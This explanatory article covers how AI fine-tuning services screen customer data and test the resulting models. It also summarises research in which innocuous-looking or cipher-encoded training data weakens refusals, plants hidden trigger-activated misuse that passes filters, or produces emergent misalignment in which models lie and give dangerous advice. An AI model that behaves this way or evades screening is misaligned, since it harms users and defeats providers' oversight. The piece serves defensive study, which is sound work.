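# How AI providers screen customers' fine-tuning data for hidden misalignment

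## Fine-tuning services and what screening is meant to catch

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller set of examples, so that it does a particular job better or in a particular style. Several companies sell this as a service, in which the customer supplies the examples and the provider trains its own closed model on them and runs the result on its own computers. A model is closed when the provider doesn't release its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. According to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024), thousands of organisations trained hundreds of thousands of models in the first eight months or so after the company opened its self-serve product in August 2023. OpenAI is now closing that product, but other providers still offer fine-tuning. AWS's *Customize your model to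 improve its performance for your use case* describes a similar service on Amazon Bedrock, called "model customization".

A customer's data can also make a model worse, both for the customer and for other people. Training can make the model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, teach it to help one particular person with something illegal, or change its behaviour on subjects the data doesn't cover. Providers therefore screen the data, the resulting model or both. The hardest cases involve covert misalignment, where a model learns harmful behaviour from fine-tuning but ordinary checks of the data or the model miss it.

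### What goes in and what comes back

An online shoe shop that wants an assistant for its help chat might collect 2,000 old conversations in which its best staff answered well. It would put each on one line of a text file, with the customer's question followed by the reply the assistant should give. In one, a customer might ask to return shoes worn outdoors, and the reply would explain the thirty-day rule, politely decline and offer a discount. Nothing in the file would be objectionable to a stranger.

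The file could be much smaller. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* sets the minimum at ten examples and reports improvements with 50 to 100. The shop uploads its file, picks a base model (the provider's model before the customer's training) and starts a job, which may take minutes or hours. The shop can also start from a model produced by an earlier job, and then the newest file contains only part of the customer's training data.

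The shop gets back a name for its fine-tuned model, which it includes in requests to the provider's API, the interface through which the shop's software sends text to the model and receives replies. The weights stay with the provider. For models that Microsoft hosts this way, its *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog* states that the customer has exclusive use of the fine-tuned model and may delete it, but cannot download it. OpenAI also saves usable copies from the last three passes through the data, so testing only the final version would leave the others unexamined.

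The shop's file suits supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the replies in the file. OpenAI's *Direct preference optimization* gives the format for preference training, in which each row pairs a question with a better and a worse reply, and the model learns to favour the better one. OpenAI's *Model optimization* describes reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model writes its own replies, a grader defined by the customer scores them, and training reinforces the replies that score well. What the model learns then depends on the grader too, so a provider can't predict it by checking only the rows.

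Much of the risk in supervised fine-tuning comes from its training objective. The customer's file consists of pairs (x₁, y₁) to (xₙ, yₙ), where x is a question and y is the reply. The model gives each reply some probability p(y | x), and training changes the weights in small steps to reduce the sum of −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ), which falls as the uploaded replies become more probable. The sum has no term for refusals, honesty or anything else that the provider trained into the base model earlier. Those behaviours depend on the same weights, so they persist only to the extent that the new training happens to preserve them. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) gives much the same explanation for why fine-tuning can do damage even without an attacker.

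### Four places to check

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its chances to intervene, because anyone can download the model, alter it and run it in private. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that users can disable any filters supplied with the model, and that the developer can neither monitor its use centrally nor recall the copies. They note that OpenAI was able to withdraw an update of GPT-4o in 2025, after outside evaluation found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm, because it hosts that model. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights are public and which was downloaded more than three million times a month.

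A fine-tuning service leaves the provider in a better position, with four places to check:

- **The data.** Before training, the provider can examine single rows or the file as a whole, and refuse the job.
- **The training run.** *Antibody* (2026), a paper on defences against harmful fine-tuning, assumes a provider with full control of this stage. Such a provider can, for instance, mix examples of safe behaviour into the customer's data.
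- **The fine-tuned model.** The provider can question the model, compare it with the base model or examine its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing text), and withhold it if something looks wrong.
- **The use.** Every prompt and answer passes through the provider's systems, which can filter them. The provider can also suspend the customer or withdraw the model.

Checking the data can stop a job before the provider spends anything on training, but the provider has to predict how the data will affect the model. Testing the fine-tuned model shows how it behaves, though only on the prompts the tester thought to try. Monitoring covers the prompts people really send, but it starts only after the model is in service. It may also be incomplete. For example, Microsoft lets approved customers opt out of prompt storage and human review, although automated review may continue.

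Sources differ on how much safer this makes a closed model. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) argued that a fine-tuning API brings a closed model much closer to an open one in risk, because its researchers had removed the safeguards of both kinds just as easily and cheaply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) groups API fine-tuning with closed forms of access and treats releasing the weights as a separate, irreversible step. The two positions are compatible. A customer of a fine-tuning service may be able to change a model about as thoroughly as someone who downloads one. The provider's remaining advantage is the chance to notice a problem and act on it, which depends on the quality of its checks.

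### Three bad outcomes

Weakened refusals have been documented the longest. In the experiments described in the Stanford HAI brief, researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's service, and Meta's downloadable Llama-2-Chat on three kinds of data. Ten explicitly harmful examples, costing less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service, were enough to make the models answer a broad range of harmful requests, including kinds the examples did not cover. Between 10 and 100 examples that were not explicitly harmful, and that moderation tools did not flag, had a similar effect. Popular, entirely benign datasets also weakened refusals, though less. Both models date from 2023, but *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer open models under a common setup and again found that purely benign samples could compromise safety training.

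Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, looked for the mechanism inside Llama3-8B, a small open model. They found one direction in its activations that tracked whether a request was harmful and another that tracked whether the model was complying. After benign fine-tuning, the measure of harmfulness hardly changed on a set of harmful requests, while the measure of compliance rose considerably. Harmful and harmless requests also remained clearly separate in the model's internal representations. This suggests that the model can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but has become more willing to answer both. The evidence comes from one small model, so it is only suggestive for the much larger ones that providers host. It would help explain the shoe shop's position, because each of the 2,000 helpful replies in its file also trains the model to comply.

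A model fine-tuned to give hidden help with misuse still refuses in ordinary tests and assists only people who know how to ask. The behaviour may appear only when the prompt contains a particular feature, called a trigger, or the harmful request and the answer may both be in a code that the model learned from the training data. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* describes attacks that use such codes. Each training example looked harmless alone, and the attacks passed both human monitoring and standard content filters. Li and colleagues distinguish behaviour that needs a trigger from a general drift in safety behaviour that doesn't, and add that one attack can produce both. If someone had trained the shop's assistant this way, it could still answer every question about shoes correctly and pass a standard test of refusals.

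An assistant with weakened refusals does harm by obeying bad requests, but one whose dispositions have changed can hurt users who ask for nothing improper. A shoe retailer's assistant might mislead an honest customer about a refund, for example, or give reckless advice on an unrelated topic. This can happen through emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow flawed task leads to broad bad behaviour. Counting refusals of dangerous requests would not measure these changes, so a provider would also have to ask the model ordinary questions and judge whether its answers are honest and sensible.

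### Attacks and accidents

Customers may upload harmful data intentionally or by accident, and *Antibody* considers both cases. The shoe shop could be a front that built its file to defeat the checks. It could also be an honest business whose polite chat logs happen to weaken the model's refusals, or one that bought its logs from a contractor who secretly tampered with them. Li and colleagues draw a related distinction between attackers who can only insert samples into a training set and attackers who submit the fine-tuning job themselves and observe the resulting model.

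The difference matters for screening because only an attacker can adapt to the check. An attacker can choose the data and settings such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), and can try again after a rejection. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), which tests AI agents that investigate fine-tuning jobs, acknowledges that an adversary may devise new attacks to evade its detector. Good results on accidental harm or earlier attacks are therefore weak evidence that a check will catch an attacker who has studied it.

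Much of the defence literature also makes a simple assumption about the upload. *Surgery* (2026), another paper on defences, assumes that a proportion p of the rows is harmful and the remaining 1 − p is benign. If the contractor had planted ten bad rows in the shop's file of 2,000, p would be 0.5%. The assumption fits that case well, but it fits badly when every row is harmless by itself and the damage comes from what the rows teach together. A row-by-row check, which judges each training example alone, then has no harmful row to find.

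### Measuring a check

A provider wants to catch harmful fine-tuning jobs without turning away ordinary customers. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* states this as a constrained optimisation problem, in which the provider detects as much harm as possible while keeping the service useful to legitimate users. Rejecting every upload would stop all harmful jobs, but it would also end the business. Legitimate customers can benefit from fine-tuning. For example, OpenAI reported that customer-service satisfaction scores at SK Telecom, a South Korean operator, rose from 3.6 to 4.5 out of 5 with a fine-tuned GPT-4.

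Two rates describe how a check performs. The detection rate is the share of harmful jobs that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless jobs that it flags. Suppose a provider receives 1,010 jobs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful jobs | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Harmless jobs | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is 5 out of 10, or 50%. The false positive rate is 10 out of 1,000, or 1%. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* reports the same rates for its agent and notes that attackers can still frequently get past it.

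The share of flagged jobs that are actually harmful also depends on how common harmful jobs are. In the table, a third of the flagged jobs are harmful. If the same ten harmful jobs arrived among 100,000 harmless ones, the check would flag the same five of them, along with about 1,000 harmless jobs. At the volume OpenAI reported in 2024, a false positive rate of 1% would have produced at least 2,000 false alarms in about eight months, or eight or nine a day, if nearly all the jobs were harmless. A provider could review each flagged job again, but automatic rejection would be hard to defend to customers.

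Most checks produce a score, and the provider picks the threshold above which a job is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful jobs but also flags more harmless ones. To compare checks without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a check scores a random harmful job above a random harmless one. For example, if two harmful jobs score 0.9 and 0.6 and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are six pairs of one harmful and one harmless job. The harmful job scores higher in all of them except 0.6 against 0.7, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

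A check with a high AUROC can still be useless. Suppose that, of 100 harmless jobs, five score above every harmful job and the other 95 score below every harmful job. The AUROC is 0.95, but any threshold low enough to catch one harmful job also flags those five harmless ones, which is a false positive rate of 5%. A provider that tolerates a rate of only 1% would catch no harmful jobs.

The auditing-agent study scores whole fine-tuning jobs, whereas *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* scores individual prompts sent to models after training. A 1% false positive rate would produce far more false alarms on prompts than on jobs. If the shop's assistant handles 5,000 harmless questions a day, about 50 would set off an alarm.

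## What providers check and who can still fine-tune

OpenAI and Microsoft both sell fine-tuning of OpenAI's closed models, and both publish an outline of their screening. Each company checks the customer's file before training and tests the fine-tuned model before making it available for use. The tests look for harmful content, such as violence or hate, but neither company's published categories include deception or a general change in the model's character. OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service, which closed to new organisations in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from January 6, 2027, although Microsoft still fine-tunes some of the same models.

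### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI screens the shoe shop's file before training starts. Its guide to supervised fine-tuning doesn't mention this check, but a customer whose file failed it posted the error message on OpenAI's developer forum, in a thread titled *Fine-tuning blocked*. According to the message, the file either contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies or is an attempt to create model outputs that violate them. The message doesn't specify which reason applied or which rows caused the failure. The words "too many" imply that OpenAI tolerates a few bad rows, so the ten that a contractor planted among the shop's 2,000 might get through.

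If the file passes, OpenAI trains the model and then evaluates its behaviour in 13 categories:

| Category | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Advice | Guidance that violates OpenAI's policies |
| Illicit | Advice or instructions for illicit acts, such as shoplifting |
| Propaganda | Praise or help for an ideology, where this violates the policies |
| Sensitive | Sensitive data, where this violates the policies |
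| Highly sensitive | Highly sensitive data, where this violates the policies |
| Hate | Hatred based on race, religion, disability or another protected trait |
| Hate/threatening | Hatred combined with violence or serious harm towards the group |
| Harassment/threatening | Harassment combined with violence or serious harm towards anyone |
| Self-harm/instructions | Encouragement of self-harm, or advice on how to do it |
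| Self-harm/intent | Statements by a speaker who is harming themselves or means to |
| Sexual | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services |
| Sexual/minors | Sexual content that includes someone under 18 |
| Violence | Depictions of death, violence or physical injury |

OpenAI sets a pass threshold for each category in advance and blocks the model from deployment if too many examples in a category fail. The guide doesn't give the thresholds, the test prompts, the number of examples or the way OpenAI judges them. Without these, an outsider can't work out the check's detection rate or false positive rate.

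Thirteen tests make a false alarm more likely than a single test would. Suppose each test wrongly failed 1% of harmless models and the errors were independent. About 88% of harmless models (0.99¹³) would then pass all 13, and OpenAI would wrongly block the other 12%. The real errors probably overlap, because a model that writes threatening text could fail several tests at once, and this overlap would lower the 12% figure.

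When OpenAI blocks a model, it adds a message to the fine-tuning job that names the failed categories. Customers can see the results on the job's page or through the API. OpenAI suggests using them to decide what to fix in retraining, and it refers customers to its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, for ideas about what data to add. The results are useful to honest customers, but they would also show an attacker which part of the next attempt to change.

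All 13 categories concern the content of a text. OpenAI may have adapted them from a list for moderating messages of any kind, since the self-harm/intent category describes something a distressed user is more likely to write than an assistant is. Four of the categories (advice, propaganda and the two kinds of sensitive data) cover whatever violates OpenAI's policies, so readers can't tell from the list alone exactly what they include.

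The 13 categories in the table don't include deception, manipulation or broad misalignment. Some misaligned models would still fail. If the shop's assistant encouraged customers to hurt themselves, its replies would fall under self-harm/instructions, as long as the test prompts brought out that behaviour. But if it lied to customers about refunds, its replies could read like ordinary customer service and match none of the categories.

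OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations to make sure the model suits their purpose. Customers could do this on its Evals platform, but OpenAI has scheduled the platform to shut down on November 30, 2026, and directs users to a tool called Promptfoo instead.

### Microsoft's checks

Microsoft offers fine-tuning through Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. The service would first automatically check that the shop's file has the right format and text encoding and is smaller than 512 MB, according to Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning*.

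The November 2025 version of Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the two safety checks that follow. Before training, Microsoft evaluates the data for four kinds of harm: violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it detects harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails, and the customer receives a message listing the categories and asking for corrected data. As written, this rule could fail a job over a single passage if it were severe enough, which is stricter than OpenAI's "too many examples", but the page doesn't give the severity level.

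After training, Microsoft simulates a conversation with the fine-tuned model, as it does when testing base models, and measures how often the replies contain harmful content in the same four categories. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model and receives another message that names the categories and advises reviewing the data and resubmitting the job. Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails either check, which is fair to an honest business but also makes failed attempts cheap for an attacker.

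Microsoft's four categories cover less than OpenAI's 13. They have no equivalent of OpenAI's "illicit" category, so a model that had learned to explain shoplifting could pass. The same page lists manipulation among the risks of advanced fine-tuned models, but neither check has a category for it.

Customers can't change the thresholds, and the content filters they configure for their own applications don't affect the evaluation. Microsoft runs the checks in a private workspace for each customer, in the same geographical area as the customer's service. It stores no training data as part of the checks and keeps only the verdict, deployable or not deployable. This protects the shop's chat logs, but if the assistant later misbehaved, an investigator would find little in the evaluation record to help explain why.

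Microsoft also lets customers pause a fine-tuning job partway and deploy the unfinished model, but only after Microsoft has completed its safety evaluations. Customers can also choose to have the model deployed automatically as soon as training succeeds. Microsoft's evaluation may then be the only test anyone runs before the model is available to users.

The 2025 page covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. By May 2026, Microsoft also offered fine-tuning of the GPT-4.1 family, the reasoning model o4-mini and several models with public weights. Microsoft's evaluation of paused jobs applies to OpenAI's models generally, which suggests that the newer ones get similar checks, but the page on safety evaluation doesn't confirm this.

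### Rejections that customers could not explain

Some OpenAI customers have complained that the checks rejected harmless data. One customer reported in the thread *Fine-tuning blocked* that the same file had worked for fine-tuning GPT-3.5 but failed with every GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o model. This customer had also run the data through OpenAI's public moderation classifier, a model that scores text for categories of harmful content, and no row reached 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The customer asked OpenAI for an explanation, but the thread contains no answer from the company. Another participant complained about investing time and money in a dataset that OpenAI could block a month later.

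If the first customer's account is right, OpenAI's file check must use something besides the public classifier, or apply it differently. The error message also suggests this, because it refers to an attempt "to create model outputs" that break the rules, and that depends on what the whole file would teach the model. But nobody else in the thread saw the data, so the file may have contained a real problem that the customer missed.

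The other complaint, *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, is about the test of the finished model. A customer fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini to turn questions about data into analysis plans, and the resulting model failed the test. The customer then retrained on an older dataset whose model had passed, using the same settings and the same seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), and this time the model failed too.

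Someone replied in that thread that OpenAI had released an update to keep the problem from recurring, and that customers might have to wait a day or two before retrying a rejected job. The person wrote about OpenAI in the third person and may not have worked there. If the reply is accurate, the fault was in OpenAI's system rather than the customer's data.

Chance can also produce inconsistent verdicts. Microsoft warns that even fine-tuning jobs with the same seed and settings may occasionally give different results, and the evaluation adds more randomness if the prompts or the model's answers vary. Suppose a model gives unacceptable answers to 4% of the possible prompts in some category, and the provider tests it on 100 of those prompts drawn at random, blocking any model with more than five failures. Under a binomial distribution, the provider would block this model about 21% of the time.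 A provider could make such verdicts more stable by using more prompts or by repeating the test when a result falls close to the threshold.

Forum posts show that an honest customer may be unable to work out what to change, even after reading the provider's message. They can't be used to estimate how common wrongful rejections are, because customers whose jobs pass have little reason to post.

### OpenAI's withdrawal

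OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in three steps, according to its *Deprecations* page. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never fine-tuned a model. On July 2, it also stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create jobs until January 6, 2027. OpenAI also added a notice of the closure to its 2024 announcement, *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o*.

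Existing fine-tuned models keep running until OpenAI retires their base model. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer with models built on GPT-4.1 mini worried that the money spent on training them would be wasted. In October, OpenAI announced that GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and their fine-tuned versions would shut down on January 14, 2027. A model trained on January 5 would last about nine days. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for longer access.

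*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained its decision to developers. OpenAI wrote that newer base models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, that prompting (giving the model instructions) is now cheaper and faster, and that it was "seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". The quoted passages don't mention safety. In *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, one customer on the forum thought that OpenAI might be saving money and another suspected a shortage of computing power, but neither offered evidence.

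Whatever the reason for the closure, it limits who can attack the service. Since May, nobody has been able to open a new account and submit a harmful file. An attacker now needs access to an organisation that has fine-tuned before and was still using a fine-tuned model around the start of July, and after January 6 even that access won't be enough.

Sawers also cites Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes AI monitoring tools. Voss thinks a few companies with specialist teams and their own computing clusters are training models more than ever, while most others now improve the prompts and tools around an unchanged model. If Voss is right, some of the most intensive customisation happens on customers' own machines, where no fine-tuning service can screen it.

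### Closed models that customers can still train

In December 2026, most of the closed models on offer for fine-tuning are from earlier generations. The availability of several depends on when the customer signed up:

| Service | Closed models | Who can train them | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini; GPT-4o for work with images | Active existing customers, until January 6, 2027 | November 2026 |
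| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, the GPT-4.1 family, o4-mini | Existing customers, until at least April 2027 | June 2026 |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-5 | Customers in a private preview | May 2026 |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini | Enterprise customers | May 2026 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Anthropic's Claude | Enterprise customers | May 2026 |

OpenAI reduced the number of models customers could fine-tune before it closed the service. It scheduled GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, along with their fine-tuned versions, for retirement on October 23, 2026. According to a participant in the forum discussion of the closure, o4-mini was the only model OpenAI offered for reinforcement fine-tuning. Sawers reports that OpenAI won't add models during the wind-down, so its GPT-6 models won't be available for fine-tuning.

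Microsoft, by contrast, has extended access to fine-tuning. In February, Microsoft (2026) gave customers until March 31 to start fine-tuning GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini if they wanted to keep access. It promised those who did that they could keep training until at least the end of September 2026 and use the resulting models until March 2027. By June, Microsoft had postponed both dates by about six months. Between February and June, Microsoft (2026) also opened reinforcement fine-tuning of o4-mini to more than 13 of its regions at lower prices. At the end of October, Microsoft's *AI on Azure* still listed supervised, preference and reinforcement fine-tuning among the methods available for supported models.

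How long new customers can fine-tune is less certain. Under the June schedule, they could train a model only until Microsoft retired the base model, which for most of these models meant October 2026. Some of those dates have since changed. The June schedule had one version of GPT-4o retiring on October 1, but KBY Technologies' *Microsoft Foundry Retires 29 Models by 31 January 2027*, a count made in December from Microsoft's live schedule, gives January 14, 2027.

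For base models, Microsoft decides who counts as an existing customer separately for each subscription, so a company's new subscription doesn't inherit the access of its old one. If Microsoft applies the same rule to fine-tuning, an attacker who lost one account couldn't regain access to these older models by opening another.

The entries for Google and Amazon come from Sawers, who wrote in May that both still offered managed fine-tuning to enterprise customers. Sawers doesn't specify which versions of Gemini and Claude customers could fine-tune, or describe how Google, Amazon or Anthropic screens the data and tests the resulting models. The processes that OpenAI and Microsoft have published don't show what the other three companies do.

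A shop that moves its GPT-4.1 fine-tuning job from OpenAI to Microsoft can keep the same base model and the same 2,000 conversations. But if Microsoft applies its 2025 process to GPT-4.1, the published test of the finished model would cover four categories instead of OpenAI's 13. Only OpenAI's test has a separate category for advice on committing crimes, and neither test has one for deception.

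## How harmless-looking data can misalign a model

The same reply in a training dataset can have different effects on a model depending on the question before it, which model wrote it and what the base model already treats as true. The evidence comes from experiments published since 2023, many of them on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which some customers of OpenAI and Microsoft can still fine-tune.

### Refusals weakened by ordinary instructions

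In 2023, the researchers behind the Stanford HAI brief measured how much everyday training data weakens refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of ordinary requests with helpful answers. They also trained Llama-2-Chat on LLaVA-Instruct, which teaches a model to discuss images. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests, covering 11 uses that OpenAI's or Meta's policies prohibited, and had GPT-4 score the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5:

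| Training data | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| Alpaca | Llama-2-Chat | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Dolly | Llama-2-Chat | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Llama-2-Chat | 0% | 18.8% |

The models lost only part of their caution, since most answers still scored below 5. Requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning succeeded more often than other kinds in every case the researchers presented, so a provider that tested only for hate and violence might underestimate the damage.

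Qi and colleagues offered two explanations. Fine-tuning may make a model forget some of its safety training, or helpfulness and caution may conflict, so that training for one weakens the other. The later *DataShield* experiments fit the second explanation better, because the fine-tuned model still recognised harmful requests.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues found a different kind of damage in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 Python programming tasks. In each example, the user asked for ordinary code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. In conversations unrelated to programming, the resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount in *Conditional misalignment*. The term "emergent misalignment" comes from this result.

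Betley and colleagues measured the effect by asking the model eight open questions that an ordinary assistant would answer harmlessly. In one, the user wanted to make money quickly, and in another the user was bored. A second model rated each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and, to exclude gibberish, at least 50 for coherence.

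*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on these eight questions, which the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. Nadaf warns that rates depend strongly on the questions. The 6% figure probably better indicates how often such a model would misbehave on questions nobody had selected.

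Betley and colleagues also built two control datasets. In the secure-code control, the assistant answered the same requests with safe code, and models trained on it did not become broadly misaligned. In the educational control, the assistant gave the same insecure code as in the original data, but the user explicitly asked for it and gave a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. Those models also stayed aligned on the standard questions. Since the replies were identical to the original ones, the difference must have come from the requests. Betley and colleagues suggested that giving flawed code to a teacher who asks for it does not imply bad intentions.

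Stating an educational purpose can change what a model learns, but later results show that it doesn't reliably keep the model aligned. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the educational control data and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions, but a rate of 7.1% when they reworded the prompts to resemble the training data. GPT-4o reached only 0.3% in the same test. Nadaf trained a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-14B, and found misaligned answers slightly more often after the educational data (4.5 to 8.0%) than after the original insecure code (1.8 to 5.2%).

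The effect also occurs outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on advice about health, law, car maintenance and five other subjects. Incorrect advice on any of the eight subjects made the model broadly misaligned, while correct advice did not. Subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones, and they are harder for a reviewer to find. When the researchers mixed correct and incorrect answers, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the health answers or three-quarters of the code answers were wrong. The shoe shop's ten bad rows out of 2,000 would be far below either share, although Wang and colleagues note that other kinds of tampering have worked with much smaller shares.

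Fine-tuning data can misalign a model even after the worst answers are filtered out. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on bad medical, legal and security advice. Earlier researchers had already removed anything that was overtly harmful or that safety classifiers flagged. All four models still became misaligned, at rates between 17% and 35%, while models trained on good advice in the same subjects stayed below 0.5%.

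An emergently misaligned model may still refuse dangerous requests. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) saw no strong change on a standard test of harmful requests, even though their model had started giving harmful answers to innocent questions.

### Traits passed on through unrelated data

An expert reading the bad medical advice could see that it was wrong. In subliminal learning, a model picks up another model's trait from data that does not mention the trait, so even an expert would find nothing wrong with it.

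Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with a teacher model and a student model. They gave the teacher a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats, and had it do something unrelated, such as continuing lists of numbers. They filtered out any references to the trait, then fine-tuned the student on the remaining output. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes named the cat, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes answers that contained cat puns. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, which they trained through OpenAI's own service. A love of cats is harmless, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) lists later experiments in which models passed on capabilities and behaviour that stays hidden until triggered in the same way.

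In the original experiments, the effect appeared only when the teacher and the student shared a base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent between models with a common origin, but that recent work has also found some transfer between different models when the teacher's prompts cover a broad range of subjects.

One proposed explanation is that the teacher's instruction changes its activations in roughly the way that adding a fixed vector would. This shift leaves faint statistical traces in the numbers the teacher generates, and the student learns a similar vector because it helps predict those numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested this idea by removing the learned direction from the student's activations, which eliminated nearly all of the effect. Removing the teacher's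 direction while generating the data prevented the effect entirely. The explanation would also account for why it matters that the teacher and student share an origin, since a given direction is likely to mean the same thing only in models that do.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes developed preferences for things similar to the teacher's trait instead of acquiring that exact trait. A provider that knew the teacher's traits could therefore predict the student's only approximately.

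The effect may also depend on how the student is trained. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of its fine-tuning procedure, so outsiders can't easily tell whether this objection applies to the results on GPT models.

An honest customer could accidentally meet the main condition, which is that the teacher and student share a base model. For example, the shoe shop might have too few good conversations, use GPT-4.1 to write another thousand, and then fine-tune GPT-4.1 on them. This would matter only if the shop's instructions to the teacher, or an earlier round of fine-tuning, had given it an unwanted trait, but no one could tell from the conversations whether that had happened.

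### The persona explanation

A narrow lesson may spread so widely because of how the model first learned from books, forums and other text. While learning to predict that text, it learns to imitate many characters. Later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic argue that further training examples then act as evidence about what this Assistant is like. Training on an example in which the Assistant answers a question a certain way makes it more like the sort of character who would give that answer.

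An example with invented numbers shows how this could explain the coding experiments. Suppose the odds that the Assistant is malicious rather than conscientious start at 1 to 99, and that a malicious character is ten times as likely to put a security flaw into code that a user requested in good faith. By Bayes' rule, each example of flawed code multiplies the odds by ten, so after three examples they are 1,000 to 99, a probability of about 91%. If the user has asked for flawed code to teach a class, both characters are about equally likely to supply it, so the odds stay at about 1 to 99 however many examples follow. Fine-tuning adjusts weights gradually and doesn't perform this calculation, but the example shows why the request can matter as much as the reply.

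Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They compared its activations before and after training on bad advice, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates activations into features that people can often interpret. Out of 2.1 million features, they identified the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. They named the strongest the "toxic persona" because it was most active on text in which morally questionable characters speak. Several of the others tracked sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from those of misaligned models suppressed such answers. Vetter and colleagues got similar results in their four open models. In one, strengthening a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, well above the highest rate they reached by fine-tuning.

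If fine-tuning selects an existing persona, that persona should be detectable before fine-tuning begins. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that track character traits, through the training of two open models. In one of them, OLMo-3, the vectors were present within the first 0.22% of pre-training (the initial stage of learning from text) and could still largely steer the finished assistant.

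Nadaf extracted a persona subspace, a small group of such directions, from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Blocking it throughout training on bad data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random subspace of the same size had no effect. Adding it to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers. Intervening on the subspace changed the model's behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so it may have interfered with more than the persona. The results also come from only one medium-sized model.

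### Results that complicate it

Some results don't fit the persona account easily. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned Kimi-K2.6, an open model, on short stories in which one person helps another with either a spreadsheet or an emotional problem. In one set, the helper gave good advice and never said they disliked spreadsheets, but their body language suggested it. Two AI judges screened out stories that stated the preference openly. After this training, the assistant chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 16% of the time, compared with 43% after neutral stories and 66% after stories in which the helper seemed to enjoy spreadsheets. Its preferences also shifted on logic puzzles, although none of the stories included them.

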